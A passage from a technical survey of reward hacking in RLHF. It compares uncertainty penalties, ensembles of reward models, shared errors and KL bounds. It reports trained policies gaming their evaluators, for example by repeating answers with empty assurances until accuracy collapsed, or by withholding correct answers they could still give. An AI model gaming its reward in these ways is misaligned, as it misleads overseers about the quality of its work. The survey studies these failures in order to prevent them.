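PURM measures uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than by σ itself. It then subtracts λ times the average overlap from the answer's reward. During PPO, the other answers are ones the policy has recently written. An invented example shows how this works when λ is 10 and the typical answer's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

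| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap with typical answer | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| High, more certain | 3 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.2 |
| High, less certain | 3 | 3 | 0.62 | −3.2 |
| Low, more certain | −3 | 1 | 0.32 | −6.2 |

Between the two high-scoring answers, the penalty favors the one with the more certain reward, as intended. But it also moves a clearly bad answer above a typical one and widens the lead of an overrated answer whose estimated uncertainty is low. Overlap measures how hard it is to distinguish an answer's predicted reward from other rewards, which is different from the model's uncertainty about that answer.

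The paper's tests suggest that PURM responds to both kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. It was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat. An ensemble's disagreement followed neither pattern. This is not necessarily a fault on the reversed labels, because five models trained on random labels can all correctly learn that raters have no consistent preference. The failure on unfamiliar subjects and languages is more worrying if the disagreement is used to penalize epistemic uncertainty.

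For the PPO test, the reward models had 8 billion parameters and the policy had 3 billion. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| WCO, five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| UWO, five models | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline without raising the peak much, while PURM did both. The paper also tested three penalty sizes. With λ = 0, the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model, so the second output alone brought little benefit. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 in overlap offsets five points of reward, so the policy gains little by improving its answers.

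Of the three values, λ = 10 worked best, but they are too far apart to show how precisely a developer must choose λ. The suitable value also depends on the reward scale, since overlap never exceeds 1 while rewards can be any size. The paper compares methods by training step rather than drift, so a slower-moving policy could explain some of the delay in the decline.

### Distance from the reference policy's answers

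Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, first train a reward model to compress each answer into features that help predict preferences and to discard other information. They call it InfoRM. They then calculate the average μ and covariance Σ of the features in the reference policy's answers, and penalize the distance of each new answer s:

$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s-\mu)}$$

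This resembles AdvPO's uncertainty formula, but the matrix describes the reference policy's answers instead of the preference data. It therefore penalizes drift from the reference policy, measured in features. Rewording an answer can change its probability a lot while barely changing these features, so the policy has more freedom than under a KL penalty.

With the same InfoRM reward model and a Llama 2 7B policy, the distance penalty beat the KL penalty by 57% to 13% on requests for help, according to GPT-4, but by only 30% to 24% on prompts that test harmlessness. Compared with no penalty, it won by 28% to 24% on requests for help and by 39% to 16% on harmlessness prompts, where more reward hacking occurred.

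The method depends on the compressed features. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were distant in InfoRM's features, but distant answers in an ordinary reward model's features were not reliably exploits. A distance penalty may therefore work much less well when added to an existing reward model.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient, and only n limits its drift. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adds a penalty for answers that look unusual, adapting a technique that encourages reinforcement-learning agents to explore. In that technique, a network tries to predict some property of each situation, and the agent earns a bonus where the prediction is poor, because the situation is probably new. The paper turns this bonus into a penalty, which it calls caution.

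Their predictor is a small network that learns to reproduce the internal features of a frozen reward model. They train it on the policy's own answers to GSM8K training problems, without labels. The squared prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They put rewards and errors on a common scale, subtract λ times the error from each reward, and choose the answer with the highest result. The extra scoring takes about as much computation as the reward model itself.

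A predictor that is too capable works less well, because it can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers. In one test, a full-sized predictor had about half the error of a lightweight one but led to final accuracy about two points lower.

The policy in the main experiment was Llama 3.2 3B, and n went up to 512, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats. The reward model came from OpenAssistant. GSM8K resembles the predictor's training data, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

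| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and slightly raised the best accuracy on all three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues say GSM8K accuracy improved with every increase in n, but it ended 1.5 points below its peak. All three rules drift by about the same amount at any given n, so the penalty did not work by reducing drift.

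On the two harder benchmarks, the best strategy was to ignore the reward and choose the most familiar answer. Using the reward model made the results worse there, though a better reward model might change how the strategies rank. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model gave higher scores to long, elaborate answers whether or not they were correct.

Some of the improvement also came from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to follow a particular marker. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easier problems contained the correct result but some omitted the marker, and that choosing familiar answers filters those out. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A simple format check might have achieved part of the gain.

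When the researchers varied λ on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at λ = 0.8. In this sweep, λ = 1 means ignoring the reward, so λ = 0.8 seems to give the penalty four times the weight of the reward. The paper's list of settings instead gives λ = 0.2, which reached only 72.5% in the sweep. Predicting the features of a random network, as some exploration methods do, reached a final accuracy of only 74.9% at most.

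Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear model. They assume that the learned reward can be wrong only on features the predictor did not train on, so the theorem does not cover errors on familiar answers.

### A guarantee for best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same chi-squared divergence as the earlier work on DPO to limit how far the choice of answers can shift, instead of estimating each answer's uncertainty. If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error under a new policy is at most ε√C, where C is the coverage coefficient. For best-of-n, C is about n/2, so this error bound rises to 16ε at n = 512.

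A penalty of βC/2 can keep this error under control, because for any β:

$$\frac{\beta C}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta} \;\ge\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

The learned reward minus the left-hand side therefore never exceeds the true reward. If β = ε/√C, where C is the value for some comparison policy, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward falls short of the comparison policy by at most 2ε√C. This bound is about 11ε when the comparison policy is best-of-64. Drawing more samples does not worsen the bound, because the extra samples only help the method imitate the penalized policy more closely.

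The penalized policy multiplies each answer's original probability by (reward − c)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. One can sample from it by drawing answers from the reference policy and accepting higher-scoring ones more often. In practice, nobody knows ε or the best policy's C exactly, so β still needs tuning.

Yu, Block and colleagues report that this method stops performance from falling as n grows but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n when the latter uses its best n. They attribute this to the penalty treating all rare answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They did not run the method themselves, so there is no direct comparison with caution.

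### Familiar mistakes and a second drift penalty

A measure of unfamiliarity can flag an answer far from the training data even when every member of an ensemble confidently overrates it. None of these experiments isolates that advantage. When Zhang and colleagues applied an uncertainty penalty to each answer, their feature-based estimate beat an ensemble 64% to 26% on summaries, but the ensemble's reward models were less than half the size of the single reward model.

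Such a measure may amount to a second drift penalty, depending on which answers it treats as familiar. Miao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use the policy's own earlier answers, so both penalize a kind of drift that KL doesn't capture. AdvPO uses the preference data. In Coste's experiment, the reference policy wrote that data, so AdvPO's penalty would largely coincide with a KL penalty. In Eisenstein's dialogue task, a much larger model wrote the data, so a policy could move toward it and away from its own starting point. A KL penalty would penalize that move, but AdvPO's uncertainty estimate might not.

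Neither approach is likely to stop an exploit made of ordinary answers, such as the lists in Eisenstein's dialogue task. Individual replies with lists were familiar, and only the policy's overuse of them was new. A penalty computed separately for each answer can't detect that change. AdvPO could, because its penalty depends on the average over answers, but that penalty would be small if the training data covered lists well. A KL penalty would also detect the change, but only weakly. If the reference policy used lists 8% of the time, a policy that used them 50% of the time would add about 0.6 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.05 would reduce its reward by 0.03 points.

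## Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

An ensemble-based uncertainty penalty lowers the reward only for answers on which the reward models disagree. Most of the exploits that survived Eisenstein's ensembles were answers that all the models overrated. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores can determine how much of the error is shared without outside evidence or further assumptions.

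### Two parts of an error

Suppose J reward models score an answer whose true quality is q. Model j gives it the score:

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

The shared error c is the same for every model, and the individual error uⱼ belongs to model j alone. Both average zero over the reference policy's possible answers to a prompt, and they are independent of each other. The mean score then has an error ē, which is c plus the average of the individual errors. Its variance is:

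$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement D is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both q and c, so only the individual errors remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces the errors that differ from model to model, and disagreement measures only those errors. Five reward models can therefore give an answer nearly the same score even when that score is far too high. Their scores can also vary widely around a mean that is nearly right.

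Let σ² be the total error variance of one model and ρ the fraction of it that is shared, which is also the correlation between two models' errors. The variance of the mean's error becomes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The *effective size* of the ensemble, J_eff, is the number of fully independent models whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. If ρ is 0.5, five models count as 1.67 and ten as 1.82. The effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, however many models are added.

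### Why the scores cannot identify the shared part

The proof takes only a few lines. Let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, such as a bonus for length. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and the shared error is c − h instead of c. Every score stays the same:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

Five reward models might all score a long summary one point above a short one. The long summary may really be better by a point, or the two may be equally good and all five models may overrate length. The scores are identical in both cases, so the mean, the minimum, the variance and anything else computed from them are identical too. Adding a sixth model with the same bias would not help.

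The proof does not rule out that an uncertainty penalty could reduce shared errors indirectly. If shared and individual errors both grow as answers become less like the training data, penalizing disagreement will also steer the policy away from shared errors. This may partly explain why the penalty helped in some of the PPO experiments. But checking that assumption requires evidence other than the ensemble's own scores.

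Disagreement can also fail to reveal individual errors. If these errors are normally distributed and have the same spread for every answer, the mean and variance of the scores are statistically independent. A high variance then does not indicate that the mean is too high, and penalizing it only adds noise. The penalty is more useful when the errors are spread more widely for some answers than for others, because choosing the highest score then favors those answers.

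### What best-of-n sampling can exploit

Small errors matter more when a policy searches for them. Suppose best-of-n sampling keeps the answer with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab define its overstatement as that score minus the answer's true quality. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, they prove that:

$$\text{expected overstatement} \le \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

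To derive this, let zᵢ be the error in the mean score of answer i. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest zᵢ. For any positive t, exp(t · max zᵢ) is at most the sum of the n terms exp(tzᵢ), each of which averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the average largest error by (log n)/t + tv/2, and the t that minimizes this bound gives the formula.

The table applies the bound to best-of-32 sampling with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The last two columns give averages, assuming that quality and errors are independent and normally distributed and that quality has the same variance as one model's error. An average answer from the reference policy has a quality of zero.

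| Reward models | v | Upper bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | True quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.69 |

Going from one model to five raises the quality of the chosen answer by 0.18, and adding more models, however many, raises it by at most another 0.05. Five models with the same individual errors but no shared error would do better than any number of models with the shared error. A perfect reward model would reach a quality of 2.07.

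This example understates the danger because its errors are independent of quality, so true quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero at every step. A policy trained with PPO can break that condition by moving toward answers that all the reward models overrate.

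### An audit with small models

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of an ensemble of four open reward models, two built on DeBERTa (a small language model from Microsoft), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two policies, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, wrote up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. Afrin and Shihab used a larger reward model, built on Llama 3, as a proxy for true quality.

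| Policy | Effective size of four models | Overstatement, one model | Overstatement, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 1.56 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | 1.49 | 1.27 | 0.69 |

The ensemble reduced score inflation by at least a third but improved the choice of answers less. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best of the 32 fell from 1.80 to 1.62 for one policy and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the other. Because the audit included only one ensemble of four models, some of the improvement may have come from the particular models added rather than their number.

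The effective size of about 1.5 may also be too low. The grader stands in for true quality, so any error it makes appears in the measured error of every reward model and looks exactly like a mistake they share. If four reward models had independent errors, and the grader's error were as large as each of theirs, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5 and the four would appear to have an effective size of only 1.6.

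Afrin and Shihab propose using two graders whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They calculate the ensemble's error against each grader and take the covariance of the two results, which cancels the graders' noise on average. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single grader gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two graders gave 0.62. But real graders with independent errors are hard to find. Two reward models from different families ranked answers to open-ended prompts in partly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.21.

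Another test avoided this problem by using GSM8K, where a program can check the final answer. Five reward models chose among 32 answers from the smaller policy to each of 120 questions. For 44 of the questions, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to model shared influences on the scores | 11 |
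| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |

No rule differed significantly from the plain mean on this measure. The five-model mean chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and it inflated scores less. The test used one task and one very weak policy, which answered correctly only about 3% of the time, and the three rules that scored above the mean did so by a single problem. The test is too small to rule out a useful difference between rules, but it gives no sign that penalizing disagreement recovers correct answers that averaging misses.

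### How closely disagreement follows error

The test by Gleave and Irving described earlier avoided this kind of grader noise. They treated one reward model as the truth and used it to generate the labels for their ensembles, so that model's predictions were correct by definition. They measured an ensemble's error by how far its predicted preference probabilities were from the true ones. The highest correlation they found between disagreement and error was 0.36, which explained only about 13% of the variation in error and came from an ensemble of 42 models. With three models, the correlation was about 0.25.

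Noise in the variance estimate can't account for most of this weakness. The formula that gives a relative error of 100% for a variance estimated from three scores gives only 22% for one estimated from 42. Shared errors are a plausible explanation, since all the members came from one pretrained model. The true uncertainty may also have varied too little between pairs of summaries to predict much.

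Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that ensembles of thousands of models might be sufficient. The covariance argument gives a reason to doubt this, because adding members makes the estimate of individual errors more precise but does not measure the shared error. When they used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Yet the predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall. A reward model can have the right level of confidence on average and still give little indication of which answers it misjudges.

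Disagreement seems more informative when it is extreme. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same gold-labeled comparisons with different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to provoke disagreement. They conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may add noise. But PPO moves the policy away from ordinary answers, so the penalty may become more useful as training continues.

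### Models from different developers

If ensemble members are too similar because they share a pretrained model, one remedy is to use models from different developers. Several studies have measured how often such models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

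Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models developed separately should choose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance. This overlap still matters because a policy can exploit a mistake that every model makes. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate models should therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but may leave a larger fraction of them shared.

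*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones.

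| Measure on sentence pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of nine | 72.0% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94% |
| Errors when all nine models agreed | 9.1% |

Using models from different developers added little variety. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same developer. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective size to 1.93. Ambiguous sentences account for some of the overlap, but the effective size was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

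The pattern also held on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments. The effective size there was 1.99, and the vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the vote, because identifying the best model requires knowing the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for a vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

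Using several model families may still help. Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective size of nine models to about 3.5. In Eisenstein's experiments, a smaller change, using different pretraining seeds, noticeably improved gold reward. But developers should measure how correlated the errors are rather than assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

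### Training against evaluators that agree

Voting on a fixed set of questions is easier than scoring a policy that trains against the votes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, mentioned earlier for its ensemble of four model families, Rentschler and Roberts study the harder case. Before trying the ensemble, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems with the policy as its own evaluator. This raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the real answers.

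When Rentschler and Roberts extended the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. They suggest that these phrases exploited the evaluator's general tendency to agree.

Rentschler and Roberts built the ensemble by adding three fixed models: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had again learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded. The training objective had no KL term, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented or delayed the collapse.

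Shared errors can also make a policy stop doing something it does well. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. They used open models from different laboratories as judges and made them strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

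At that setting, the judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy correctly answered only twelve questions of this kind among the 750 used in training. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those twelve answers, and the policies trained on the vote then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in policies trained by single judges at the same strictness, those policies correctly named at least 90% of the capitals they had refused to name, so they had learned to withhold answers they could still produce.

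Pessimism would not have helped here, because the error was rejecting good answers, and taking the lowest of the judges' scores makes them stricter. Routine monitoring would probably have missed the problem too, because the judges' policies withheld about as many correct answers overall as policies that were trained on random rejections and abstained equally often. The difference was that the judges' policies concentrated the withheld answers in a few categories.

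### Checking some answers from outside

Since the ensemble's scores can't separate quality from shared error, a remedy has to add other information. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the training problems. When 10% of prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They tested this on the policy acting as its own evaluator, not on the four-model ensemble, but it suggests that providing a few correct answers can keep accuracy stable when adding three evaluators could not.

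The checks may work at such a low rate because the exploit was general. A policy that writes the same empty assurances for every problem gets no reward for them on the problems with known answers, so the habit brings less reward on average. But if an exploit occurs on only one prompt in 10,000, checking a random 1% of prompts would catch it, on average, only once in a million prompts.

Yue and Vance showed how much a few examples can matter by copying one judge's rejections onto the training questions and changing only the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals. The Llama policy refused to answer 97% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known when all twelve answers were rejected, and 31% when all twelve were accepted. The remaining refusals came from the grader's general strictness. Policies trained with the full answer key refused at most 2%.

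A shared error is easy to check for once someone knows which type of question it affects, but finding that type is difficult because the judges all make the same error. Developers could compare a sample of the ensemble's verdicts with reliable answers and break the errors down by type of question. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, since twelve wrong verdicts out of 750 change it by less than two percentage points.

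No program can verify most answers in open-ended writing, so people have to supply the outside evidence. In Kohli's study, panels of human annotators had an estimated effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the nine language models. People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than the models' errors are.

### Fresh labels and adversarial training

New preference labels on the current policy's answers can correct mistakes that all the reward models make because they lack data. If every model overrates padded answers because the training set had none, raters will see these answers and mark them down. Collecting new labels helped in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, though most methods improved little after the third round.

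Starting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safest, while continuing from a later policy often failed to undo early overoptimization. Better reward models may therefore not be enough if the policy has already overoptimized. However, restarting discards what the previous policy learned.

These labels came from the gold reward model that also graded the policies, so by definition they contained no mistakes. Human labels, however, can repeat a bias that every reward model has already learned from them. If raters slightly prefer long summaries for no good reason, their new comparisons will show the same preference. Those comparisons add information about the policy's new answers, but they can't be used to check whether the raters are right.

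Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before using it to train a policy. Bukharin's method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write answers that a target reward model scores above average but another scores very low. It then pairs about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labels the ordinary ones as better, and retrains the target. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

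The search found errors in large reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model rewarded answers that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the 340-billion-parameter version gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of the tested pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one.

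With a reward model retrained in this way, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. In the test with a gold reward model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that gold reward declined later and by less. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss answers that all the reward models score too highly. It looks for answers that get one high score and one low score, so it finds errors made by individual models. The attacks on one large reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, which suggests that an ensemble could also have caught those errors. To find shared errors, an adversary would need a judgment from outside the ensemble, such as from a verifier or a human rater.

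The measures of unfamiliarity discussed earlier can only partly substitute for disagreement, because using them assumes that reward models make their worst mistakes on unfamiliar answers. The former-state capitals are a counterexample, since the policy already gave these ordinary, correct answers before training.

### What a KL penalty can do

A KL penalty does not need to detect a shared error to limit the damage. The argument behind the best-of-n bound also works for any policy within a KL divergence of D nats from the reference policy. For any positive t, a standard inequality gives:

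$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar e] \;\le\; D + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t\bar e}\big] \;\le\; D + \frac{t^2 v}{2}$$

Choosing the best t limits the policy's average overstatement to:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar e] \le \sqrt{2vD}$$

An ensemble can lower v only as far as the variance of the shared error, while a KL penalty can lower D to zero. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a drift of 2.5 nats, about the same as best-of-32, the limit is 1.73 for five reward models. Using an unlimited number of models would reduce it to 1.58, and so would keeping the five and reducing the drift to 2.1 nats.

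Limiting drift also limits how much quality can improve. In the bound from Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain in quality also grows as √D, so reducing D lowers the maximum gain and the maximum overstatement in the same proportion. This fits Gao's finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

The bound also requires that very large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues consider heavy-tailed errors under a hard cap on drift, imagining a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is high, the policy may gain more by making its exploits more extreme and offsetting the extra drift by letting its other answers get worse. They expect true quality to end up close to the reference policy's, although they have not proved this for a drift cap.

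A shared error can do harm even under a fairly strong KL penalty. Yue and Vance used a KL coefficient of 0.2 in all their runs, and the policies still stopped naming capitals they knew. Learning to abstain required some drift, and the penalty did not distinguish justified abstentions from mistaken ones. With a larger coefficient, the policies might have kept naming more of the capitals they knew, but learning when to abstain would have been harder.

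Developers also need outside evidence to choose β. The drift at which true quality peaks depends on the shared error, so it can differ between two situations with identical ensemble scores. In the earlier example, the policy should move further toward long summaries if they really are better, but it should have stopped sooner if all five reward models merely overrate length.
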